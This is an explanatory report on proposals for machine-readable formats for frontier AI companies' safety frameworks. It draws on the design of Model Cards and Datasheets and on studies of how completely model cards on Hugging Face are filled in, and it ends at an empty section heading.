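# Machine-readable formats for frontier AI safety frameworks, and the precedents of Model Cards and Datasheets

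## What a safety framework is and what machine-readable means

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models explains how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from them. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. "Frontier" models are roughly level with, or beyond, the most advanced models in existence. Companies publish these frameworks as ordinary prose, on web pages or as PDF files, and each picks its own terms and layout. A machine-readable format would hold the same promises in labelled fields that software can read, sort and compare. The closest precedents are two older kinds of AI documentation, the model card and the datasheet. A model card is a short structured document about a trained model, and a datasheet is a set of answers to fixed questions about how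 and why someone made a dataset.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared three detailed frameworks: Anthropic's, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

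At the core of most frameworks is the conditional commitment: if a model reaches a stated threshold, the developer will take a named action. The second version of OpenAI's framework, which METR excerpts in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a good specimen. OpenAI sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. It tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A further threshold, "Critical", brings the safeguards forward into development, whether or not OpenAI means to deploy the model at all. (How much is "sufficiently"? The sentence contains no number, and no file format will supply one.)

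At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK and South Korea turned the practice of a few companies into a general expectation when they announced that sixteen companies had signed up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI). The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update with additional names on 7 February 2025.

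The commitments are voluntary. In the copy of the text held by AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, the signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation would keep the risk below the threshold. The text lists what a framework should cover but doesn't prescribe a format. It contains no template or shared list of terms, and a company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or something else. Much of the variety in today's frameworks results from that freedom.

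Most of the frameworks were published around the French deadline. METR's March 2025 edition already counted twelve companies with frameworks, and its December edition also lists twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other eight signatories had published no framework, IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, which accounts for all twenty signatories.

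The number of companies with a published framework has stayed at twelve since then. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, September 2026) collects every public version from "the twelve developers that have published one". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine companies, found no published framework at Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and its reviewers told Mistral to publish one.

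The documents have changed much more. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from v1.0 to v3.4, five of them from 2026. Some companies now also have a second framework. In December 2025, Anthropic set out a separate plan for complying with California's AI safety law (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework in May while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The twelve companies therefore have at least fourteen documents between them. Companies wrote the second documents because publication is no longer purely voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a framework, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, though it treats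 the level of detail a framework needs as a choice California still has to make.

### Frameworks, model cards, risk reports and safety cases

Developers publish several kinds of safety document, and people often mix them up. The examples below are invented, all for one imaginary model.

| Document | What the developer sets down in it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What it will do, across its frontier models | "We will test each new model for cyberattack skills before staff use it." |
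| Model card or system card | What it found about one model or product | "Model A completed 9 of 40 cyberattack tasks." |
| Risk report | How much risk it judges its models to pose at a given date, with current safeguards | "As of 30 June, we judge the risk from our own use of Model A to be low." |
| Safety case | An argument, from evidence, that a system is safe enough | "Model A failed every task that a serious attack would need, even with expert help, so the risk is acceptable." |

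A system card is similar to a model card but longer. A developer publishes it with a release. It usually includes safety test results and may cover a whole product.

The difference between a framework and a model card matters most to people checking whether a company keeps its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve companies on their frameworks alone. It excluded model cards and research papers, partly because a framework formally commits a company to continuing a practice, while a model card may record only what the company did once. For instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave, with no fixed list of faults to look for) in 2022. If the current framework doesn't include the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it. The paper also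 notes that xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. A reader can notice this only by comparing the framework with what xAI did afterward.

Risk reports are easy to confuse with frameworks because both cover a company's models as a group, but a risk report becomes outdated when the facts change. California's law treats the two separately. Large developers must publish a framework and also submit a risk assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

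A safety case differs from all of these in structure because it argues for a conclusion that its evidence must support. Stelling and colleagues list three usual lines of argument. The developer may argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A developer can promise in its framework to write a safety case before some risky step, but the safety case is a separate document.

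A document's title is not a reliable guide to its type. NVIDIA called its framework a "Frontier AI Risk Assessment", which sounds like a risk report. Anthropic calls its framework a "policy", and Magic calls its own an "AGI Readiness Policy". METR leaves Samsung's document out of its list of twelve, even though the title includes the word "framework". Software that sorted these documents by title would misclassify several, so a common format would have to record the document type explicitly.

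### One promise in three forms

Take a sentence from the framework of a made-up company:

> Example Lab will test each new frontier model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before any employee uses the model for internal work.

A person reads that and knows who promises what, and by when. Here is the same promise as a row in a table:

| Developer | Action | Risk | Timing | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
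| Example Lab | Capability test | Cyberattack | Before internal use | Firm |

And here it is as a record in JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text way of writing names and values that nearly every programming language can read:

```json
{
  "developer": "Example Lab",
  "action": "capability_test",
  "risk": ["cyberattack"],
  "timing": "before_internal_use",
  "strength": "firm",
  "source_text": "Example Lab will test each new frontier model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before any employee uses the model for internal work."
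}
```

Each labelled slot, such as `timing`, is a field, and `before_internal_use` is the value of that field. The table's columns are fields too, and a spreadsheet file of such rows is also machine-readable. JSON is more convenient when a field needs several values. If Example Lab also promised to test for biological risk, the square brackets after `risk` would hold a second entry, while the table would need a second row or two values in one cell.

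A schema formally defines which fields a record may contain, which are required, and what type of value each takes. The schema for this record might require every field, allow `risk` to be a list, and restrict `timing` to `before_training`, `before_internal_use`, `before_public_release` or `not_stated`.

That handful of values, each with a definition, is a controlled vocabulary. The definitions matter more than the labels. Example Lab promises to test before "any employee" uses the model, but the people who run the tests are presumably employees, so someone has to define `before_internal_use` as before anyone outside the testing team uses the model. In prose, a writer can leave this kind of ambiguity unresolved. The `strength` field needs the same care, because Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to significant actions in most frameworks.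 A format that recorded "will test" and "may test" as the same value would make the second company's commitment look stronger than it is.

Validation is the automatic check that a record obeys its schema. If a clerk types "prior to staff access" in the `timing` field, the validator (the program that does the checking) rejects the record because that phrase is not on the list of allowed values, even though any human reader would understand it. If the clerk instead misreads the sentence and enters `before_public_release`, the record passes, and only someone who compares it with the `source_text` will notice the error. A valid record also doesn't show that Example Lab has ever tested anything.

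### Why a searchable PDF is still unstructured

Most PDF files of this kind are searchable. A PDF describes pages by recording which characters appear, in what font, and at what position. Search software can find each place where a string of characters occurs, but it cannot distinguish a promise from an example or from a description of what the company used to do.

A framework can be well organised without being machine-readable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has numbered sections on risk tiers, model reporting and framework change management, with separate entries for cyber offence and loss of control. The headings help a person find the right page. Some PDFs also carry hidden tags, mainly for screen readers, that mark text as a heading, paragraph or table. These tags describe the text's role on the page, but they don't identify the developer, action and deadline within a paragraph.

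Some readers will want to know which developers promise to test their models before internal use. The reviewers in the Future of Life Institute index, for example, advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". A search for "internal use" across the frameworks will miss any company that writes "internal deployment" or "use by staff". It will also miss a relevant statement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that Critical capabilities require safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans".

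METR's December comparison found that nine of the twelve companies include something on when or how often they evaluate models; Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. But that category covers tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, and "deployment" may or may not include use by a company's own staff. A reader who wants to know which companies commit to testing capabilities before internal use still has to open each document, including any second frameworks, find the passage, work out what "deployment" covers, decide whether the company has said "will" or "may", and note the version. With records like Example Lab's, the same reader could filter for `capability_test`, `before_internal_use` and `firm`.

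Researchers already do this reading by hand, and it takes a lot of work. Stelling and colleagues applied 65 criteria to twelve companies, making 780 judgements. They went through over 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, with two people scoring and two more reviewing. Anthropic released the third version of its policy after the assessment had closed, so Anthropic's scores apply to a version the company has since replaced. Zhu traced 710 instances of commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, and checked the coding with three independent re-runs and a blind second review of every disputed row. A format could spare researchers from finding the same passages again each time somebody has a new question or a company issues a new version. A good part of the labour would remain, because researchers would still have to judge such things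 as whether a commitment is specific enough to count.

A language model can read all twelve frameworks and fill in a table within minutes, which may be enough for a quick answer. But the table would be a third party's interpretation that no developer had agreed to. Somebody would have to check it against the text, and another model or prompt might produce a different answer about what "deployment" covers. If a developer published its own record, with the source sentence attached, readers would have its own statement of whether "deployment" includes use by its staff.

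## How Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets were designed

Safety frameworks vary so much that readers struggle to compare them, and documentation for datasets and models once had a similar problem. In early 2018 machine learning had no standard way to describe a dataset or a trained model, and people who reused one often knew little about where it came from or where it failed. Several groups proposed remedies that year. The two best known are datasheets for datasets, which a team then mostly at Microsoft circulated in draft in March 2018, and model cards, which a team mostly at Google proposed some months later. Timnit Gebru worked on both, and the model card team suggested publishing the two kinds of document together. But the forms differ because the teams wanted different things from the people filling them in.

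### Datasheets and the electronics analogy

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) took its model from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In theory all capacitors follow the same idealised equations, but each type departs from them in its own way, and whether the departure matters depends on the circuit. Datasets also end up inside larger systems, and their flaws spread through those systems. The paper's examples of such harm include three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time on darker-skinned women.

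The analogy is imperfect because there were no agreed tests for datasets. Component makers' datasheets rely on standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which specify how to test a part and which close to 20,000 experts help develop. Without equivalent tests, Gebru and colleagues kept the idea of a datasheet but used questions in place of standardized measurements.

*Datasheets for Datasets* is meant for two groups. People choosing a dataset need facts about it, and people making one need a reason to stop and think. Gebru and colleagues therefore advise makers to read every question before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans, and then to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, put the number of questions at over fifty. The questions follow seven stages, and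 the sample questions below are paraphrases.

| Stage | Sample questions |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did you create the dataset? Who funded it? |
| Composition | What does each item represent? If this is a sample of something larger, how representative is it? Could someone identify individuals from it? |
| Collection process | How did you obtain the data? What did you pay the people who collected it? Did the people it describes consent, and can they withdraw? |
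| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did you change or remove? Did you keep the raw data? |
| Uses | What have people used the dataset for already? What should nobody use it for? |
| Distribution | Who outside your organisation will receive it, and under what licence? Do export controls apply? |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it? How will users hear about corrections? What happens to old versions? |

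Many of these have consequences that a user could easily miss. For example, if the creators converted their text into a "bag of words", a count of which words appear, nobody can use the result for a task that depends on word order.

The first set of questions in Datasheets for Datasets came from its authors' experience, and they revised it over roughly a year. They began by filling in datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of face photographs (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and one of film reviews. This revealed gaps, repetitions and unclear wording in the questions, even though they had picked those datasets largely because the original creators had documented them so well. Next they gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies, and in some cases watched the teams work to see where a question failed to get the kind of answer they wanted. Dozens of researchers,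 practitioners and civil servants commented on the draft, and outside lawyers reviewed it.

Three of the resulting changes are worth knowing for anyone designing a form that companies will fill in. The authors reworded questions to discourage yes/no answers. They deleted a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", because product teams tended to avoid such questions when they sat together in one place, and scattered its contents among the stages where each issue comes up. And on the lawyers' advice they stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations. They asked for the underlying facts instead, so that a creator didn't have to make a legal judgement in order to answer. (These are observations from working with the teams. Gebru and colleagues give no count of how many teams avoided what.)

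### The nine sections of a model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) says that developers and users typically found out that a model worked badly for some group only after its release, when the people it failed complained. It proposes a card of one or two pages that should let readers spot such problems beforehand and compare candidate models. The expected readers ranged from software developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions.

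The first of a model card's nine sections, Model Details, covers who built the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions. The next, Intended Use, covers the purposes and users the developers had in mind. It also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea "Model Cards for Model Reporting" took partly from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples is a text model that should not be used on passages shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

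The Factors section is probably the most original part of a model card. Developers list whatever might change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera that took the picture, or the lighting. They list both the relevant factors, which could plausibly matter, and the evaluation factors, which they report on, and they must explain any difference between the two lists. For instance, skin type is relevant to face detection, but a developer may have no test photographs labelled by skin type. If developers fill in the section honestly, readers can see which likely problems nobody has checked for.

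Under Metrics, developers name the measures they chose and explain why, state any decision threshold (the score above which the model's output counts as a "yes"), and describe how they estimated uncertainty. The choice of measure favours some people over others. The operators of a surveillance system may worry most about missing someone, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false alarms, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all the error rates and stating which ones the developers prioritised.

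The Evaluation Data section covers the test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any processing. The Training Data section should ideally give the same level of detail, but if the data are proprietary, "Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for at least the basic distribution of groups.

The Quantitative Analyses section of a model card reports results by single factors, then by combinations of factors. Mitchell and colleagues justify the combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so hiring would have looked acceptable when broken down by sex or race alone.

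The Ethical Considerations section has prompts about sensitive data, use in matters such as health or safety, possible harms, and what the developers did to reduce them. The Caveats and Recommendations section covers any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

### What the smile card and the toxicity card show

The paper includes two filled-in cards. The first is for a model that detects whether the person in a photograph is smiling. The developers trained and tested it on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and intended it for uses such as adding cartoon smiles to pictures or describing photographs to blind people. The developers rule out using it to detect emotion, since annotators labelled the photographs by physical appearance.

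The card splits results by gender (male or female), by age (young or old), and by the four combinations of the two. For each group, it gives four error rates with 95% confidence intervals. An invented example shows why all four are useful. Suppose a smile detector classifies 1,000 photographs, of which 800 show people in group A, 400 of them smiling, and 200 show people in group B, 40 of them smiling. Its overall accuracy is 92.8%.

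| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers, out of all photographs | 92.5% | 94% |
| False positive rate | "Smiling" answers, out of people not smiling | 5% | 5% |
| False negative rate | "Not smiling" answers, out of people smiling | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong answers, out of all "smiling" answers | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| False omission rate | Wrong answers, out of all "not smiling" answers | 9.5% | 2.6% |

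The detector is more accurate for group B, but when it labels someone in group B as smiling, it is wrong more than three times as often as for group A. Its error rates on smiling faces and on unsmiling faces are the same in both groups. People in group B smile less, so mistakes about unsmiling faces make up a larger share of the "smiling" labels. Splitting accuracy by group would not have revealed this, and would have suggested that the detector works better for group B.

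The real card has a similar pattern. Mitchell and colleagues found a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, and a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, meaning that the model missed many men who were smiling. A reader can check the false positive rate to see whether the model is worse at judging unsmiling older men or whether, as in the invented case, older men smile less in the photographs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the model suits applications where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out, such as picking "fun moments" from an album. That seems doubtful for older men, since the card shows that the model's "smiling" labels are wrong more often for them.

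The card also defines the false discovery rate in a way that, read literally, is closer to the false positive rate. Experts made this mistake in a paper about clear reporting. Taking definitions from a shared list would have made it less likely.

The second card is for a model that scores how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. Jigsaw developed the model in 2017 for Perspective, a service that helps human moderators, and the card rules out fully automated moderation. The card splits the test results by words that name frequently attacked groups. The testers created artificial sentences by putting each identity term into the same templates, because some groups attract far more abuse than others in real comments, which would distort the comparison.

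This card reports a measure called pinned AUC instead of any of the four error rates. Ordinary AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pinned AUC is calculated on a mix of comments that mention one group and comments about others. Without the mixing, a model that scored every comment containing "gay" too high could still get a high AUC for those comments, as long as it ranked them correctly relative to each other.

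Version 1 of the model did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", which matched what some users had noticed. The team then worked on the bias, and version 5 gave more even results. The card shows both versions side by side, so readers can see that the model failed on comments about particular groups of people and that its performance differed between versions, both of which an average would hide. But a low pinned AUC doesn't show whether the model is flagging harmless comments about gay people or letting abuse through.

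The two cards have the same nine headings, but their numbers can't be compared, which is reasonable for models that do such different jobs. The template would also let the makers of two rival smile detectors choose different age bands and different kinds of error rate, and then a reader couldn't compare those models either.

### Three other proposals from 2018

Datasheets and model cards were among several similar proposals. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a document for collections of speech and writing that records who the speakers were and who labelled the data. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, built a prototype modelled on food labels. At IBM, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, adapted the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product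 meets a standard. They documented whole services because one service may combine several models, and a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe.

| Proposal | What it documents | Form | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Datasets | Over fifty open questions | None in writing the answers |
| Model cards | Trained models | Nine named sections | Interactive charts, ideally |
| Data statements | Language datasets | Nine elements, plus a summary of 60–100 words | Standard codes for languages |
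| Nutrition labels | Datasets in table form | Seven modules, one of them compulsory | Calculates statistics and fills in some fields |
| FactSheets | AI services | Questions on purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage | Eventually fills in nearly everything |

Some of the details address problems that also arise in documenting safety frameworks. Bender and Friedman ask writers to identify each language with both a standard code, such as `en-US`, and a prose description, such as "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". Software can sort by the code, while the prose keeps details that the code omits. They also want writers to state when information is missing. In their sample statement for a set of hate speech tweets, they note that no direct information exists on the speakers' gender. A schema that includes `not_stated` among its permitted values follows the same reasoning.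 To handle revisions, Arnold and colleagues let a supplier add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any, and they require a new version for any change to the service.

### Design choices and their consequences

Open questions are easy to adapt, since a dataset's creator can drop those that don't apply and add others. Gebru and colleagues expected people in different fields to do this. Open questions can also bring out information that no designer of a form would have thought to list. But they make datasheets harder for later readers to compare, because the answers are paragraphs, possibly to different questions, and software can't match them up. Gebru and colleagues accepted this limitation, and state that datasheets don't replace schemas that classify datasets.

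The model card's named sections made it easier for others to build structured versions later, but fixed headings can go out of date. Five years after the card appeared, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (Kennedy-Mayo and Gord, 2024) proposed replacing the Ethical Considerations section with two others. One, on trustworthiness, would follow guidance published since then by the European Commission's expert group, the OECD and the American standards agency NIST. The other would keep the old prompts under the title "risk environment and risk management". Software that searches for the old heading would not find it in a card written to the new scheme. The original section was also weak from the start. On the smile card, it says only that the faces are those of public figures and that the developers inferred nothing new about them. Gebru and colleagues had dropped a similar section after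 seeing product teams avoid it.

The two papers also differ on when documentation helps. For Gebru and colleagues, much of a datasheet's value comes while its creator is writing it. If a question about consent leads someone to change how they collect data, the datasheet has already helped, even if nobody reads it. Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on helping readers compare model cards. Prompting creators to reconsider their choices favours long documents written by insiders, while making comparison easy favours short, uniform ones.

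Fabris and colleagues set out to document more than 200 datasets used in fairness research, but wrote full datasheets and nutrition labels for only the three most popular. These formats were too long to complete for every dataset with the resources they had, so they wrote short "data briefs" with set fields for the rest. They also found that good documentation can fail to reach its readers. Many studies had used a dataset called German Credit to test for sex discrimination, and the researchers had overlooked a careful essay showing that a person's sex couldn't be reliably recovered from it. They might have noticed the problem if the dataset had come with a searchable field marked "sex: unreliable".

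The three papers disagree most about automation. Gebru and colleagues concede that it would be convenient but reject it because an automated process wouldn't make dataset creators reflect. Mitchell and colleagues take no firm position. They would like digital model cards to have a slider for the decision threshold so that readers can see how the error rates change, which requires the results to be available as data. Holland and colleagues designed for software from the beginning. Their labels are JSON files, and a program fills in what it can and alerts the author to what remains. They also imagine a central collection that someone could search for a face dataset with a particular licence and more than 100,000 samples.

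Automation makes documents easier to produce and keep current, but only for some kinds of content. Holland and colleagues say that their modules on statistics take little manual effort, while those on where the data came from and what each column means take a lot. A program can count missing values but can't determine whether people consented. Safety frameworks consist almost entirely of content that people have to supply, with little beyond version numbers and dates that a program could calculate.

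### Limits the authors acknowledged

Gebru and colleagues point out that nobody can foresee every use of a dataset, and that finding bias often requires knowing people's race or gender, information that the dataset's creators may have good privacy reasons not to collect. A document written once doesn't suit a dataset that changes constantly. Datasheets also take time to write, and a frank answer may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. Gebru and colleagues believe the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but they don't measure either.

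Bender and Friedman worried about standardising data statements too early. They imagined a future in which the main professional association for language technology proposes a compulsory standard in 2026 and adopts it two years later, with strict fields to allow automated analysis. The analysis gets easier, but reviewers start rejecting papers from less well-represented institutions for faulty data statements, and other researchers stop making new datasets because they can reuse an old one and copy its statement. Companies with legal departments would presumably cope better with such a standard than a small university group. Bender and Friedman advised letting people use the format widely before standardising it. The later version 2, on the website of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, has 17 elements, up from nine in the first version.

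The limit that matters most for safety frameworks is that a model card, as Mitchell and colleagues write, "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and recommended using other checks as well, including outside audits and adversarial testing (red-teaming). Gebru and colleagues likewise say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

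Arnold and colleagues were more hopeful about standards. They argue that suppliers who choose their own tests may choose flattering ones, so all suppliers should use the same tests, defined precisely enough for customers to repeat. They suggest this might make compulsory outside testing unnecessary. That could work for an error rate on a public dataset, but it would help much less with a developer's account of how it reduces risk inside the company, because customers have no way to reproduce that.

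## How widely the cards were adopted and what they contain

Hugging Face is the largest open repository of AI models, and it displays each model's documentation file under the label "Model Card". In December 2025 the site held 2,305,649 models, and 753,881 of them, about a third, had no documentation file. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted them by downloading every file, which took nearly 18 days.

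The evidence is good on how many cards exist, weaker on how complete they are, and weakest on whether anyone uses them. A large number of cards doesn't show that they contain what readers need or that anyone reads them. Researchers tend to measure use by how often people download the model, which is unreliable because people can download a model without reading its card.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz looked for a link between documentation and downloads. Their standard was a draft template for documenting models and datasets, which a consortium at NIST issued in September 2025. They counted how many of the template's words appeared in each card, ranked the cards by that count, and compared this ranking with a ranking by downloads. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

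| Sample | Cards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Models at regular intervals down the download ranking | 16 | 0.31 |
| The most downloaded and most liked models | 39 | −0.04 |
| Up to twenty models from each of five download bands | 92 | 0.33 |

(The paper gives the size of the middle sample as 39 in one place and 21 in another.)

These are weak results. With only 16 cards, a rough 95% confidence interval around 0.31 runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so there may be no relationship. The figure for 92 cards is more precise, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the rankings. It also doesn't establish cause, since a developer with the staff to build a popular model probably has the staff to document it.

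The measure is crude because a long card will contain more of the template's words than a short one, regardless of its content. The processing also seems faulty. Bajcsy and Keyrouz list 28 template words that supposedly appear in none of the more than 1.5 million cards, among them "available", "describe", "number" and "base". One of the site's best-known models has the title "BERT base model", so "base" can't be missing. Two of the 28, "which" and "being", probably disappeared when the program removed common function words, but that wouldn't explain the others. Bajcsy and Keyrouz explain the absence of "reliability" by saying it is an open research problem, but a bug is much more likely. The correlations depend on the same word lists, so they are less trustworthy than the count of files.

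### How many models have a card

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, or 42.8%, had a card. By December 2025 the share had risen to about 67%. The number of models without a card also rose, from about 43,000 to over 750,000, because the site had roughly thirty times as many models.

Most models without cards attract few users. In 2022, models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026.

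A file labelled "Model Card" may contain very little. Fourteen of the files that Bajcsy and Keyrouz downloaded held a model's numerical weights, uploaded in the wrong place. The paper's word counts suggest that blank forms are a much more common problem. The two most frequent words across all the cards are "information" and "needed", and Hugging Face's blank template puts "More Information Needed" wherever the author has yet to write something. "Optional", "mixed" and "precision" also rank high. The template includes the phrase "mixed precision", a way of saving memory during training, so many developers may just have left the form as they found it, although Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the phrase shows developers' interest in practical detail. One card in the paper's appendix still has the heading "Model Card for Model ID", where "Model ID" is a placeholder for the model's name.

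### Which sections developers fill in

Liang and colleagues used a program to detect which sections each of the 32,111 cards contained. It searched for keywords, such as CO2 for the section on environmental impact, so the percentages are approximate.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
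| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average card had 191 words, and the top 100 averaged 521. Developers mostly described how they had trained the model. Fewer than one in five wrote about its limits or how well it performed, which is what a person choosing a model most needs to know.

A section may lack the information its heading describes. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic, they found test results in only 26.9% of the Evaluation sections. These were mostly totals for a whole test set, with little of the breakdown by group that was the main idea of the original model card. Training sections were more likely to give settings, such as how many examples the model processes at once, than to describe the data. These gaps help explain why the table looks inconsistent with a separate study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, cited in *When Models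 Meet Users* (2026), which found that only 14% had disclosed training datasets, 18% had any information about bias and 32% had a stated licence.

Tools that train a model and draft part of its card at the same time produced 542 of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found. The share of cards with a Training or Environmental Impact section was rising in 2022, while the share with each of the other sections was falling. These tools can fill in training settings and emissions without the developer's help.

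Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read the documents instead of searching them for keywords. In 2022 they collected 132 documents: 50 cards from Hugging Face, 24 from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and, for comparison, documentation for 30 GitHub models that never mentioned model cards. They turned the original proposal into 22 yes/no questions, such as whether the document explains when to use the model. A yes meant only that the document included the information, even if it was thin or wrong. They had first tried to judge quality, but the raters disagreed too much.

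For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had an answer. The exceptions were the questions about the model's type, date or version, intended uses, and kind of input. Only 32% named a use to avoid, and 35% mentioned bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements of one.

The Hugging Face cards contained about as much as the documents unrelated to model cards. Labeling a file "Model Card" evidently didn't change what people wrote in it. Company cards did best on 11 questions and GitHub cards on eight, probably because those developers had chosen the format or their employers required it.

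Two cards could both count as complete on the kind of input a model takes, yet differ greatly in how useful their answers were. One Hugging Face card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model", which didn't tell readers whether it was trained on news, social media or something else. NVIDIA's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images, gave the exact image size and warned of problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark scenes. A third of the documents (45 of 132) linked to an academic paper without summarising the key facts.

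More recently, Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields in 376 of their 500 popular models, but the text in those fields was often a general disclaimer, such as a warning that a model may produce harmful content, with no account of what the developers had tested or how the model had failed. Their categories also depend on keywords, which can't distinguish a test result from a passing mention. By that method, 256 of the 500 cards deal with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which seems high.

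*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines what a program can find in the cards. The researchers generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into a model, for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models and scored it for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100, but the fields that draw on model card documentation were on average only 19.5% complete. Some of the information counted as missing may be in the cards under headings where the program didn't look.

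Cards often use headings other than the nine in the original proposal. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards. Information on how to use the model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38, and the licence under eight. Hugging Face did not make anyone use the original headings.

Popular models tend to have better cards than unpopular ones, but among popular models, the more popular ones don't have better cards. Liang and colleagues found longer and fuller cards among the top 100 than in the whole collection, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study in which the 1,000 most-downloaded models had better documentation than the bottom 1,000. Within the popular group, however, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms a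 card contained, and Bhat and colleagues saw no significant difference between their top 100 and the next 270. The developer matters instead. Cards from Meta and Google contained many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. Since models can become very popular without good documentation, we shouldn't expect users to demand it.

### A tool that prompted authors as they wrote

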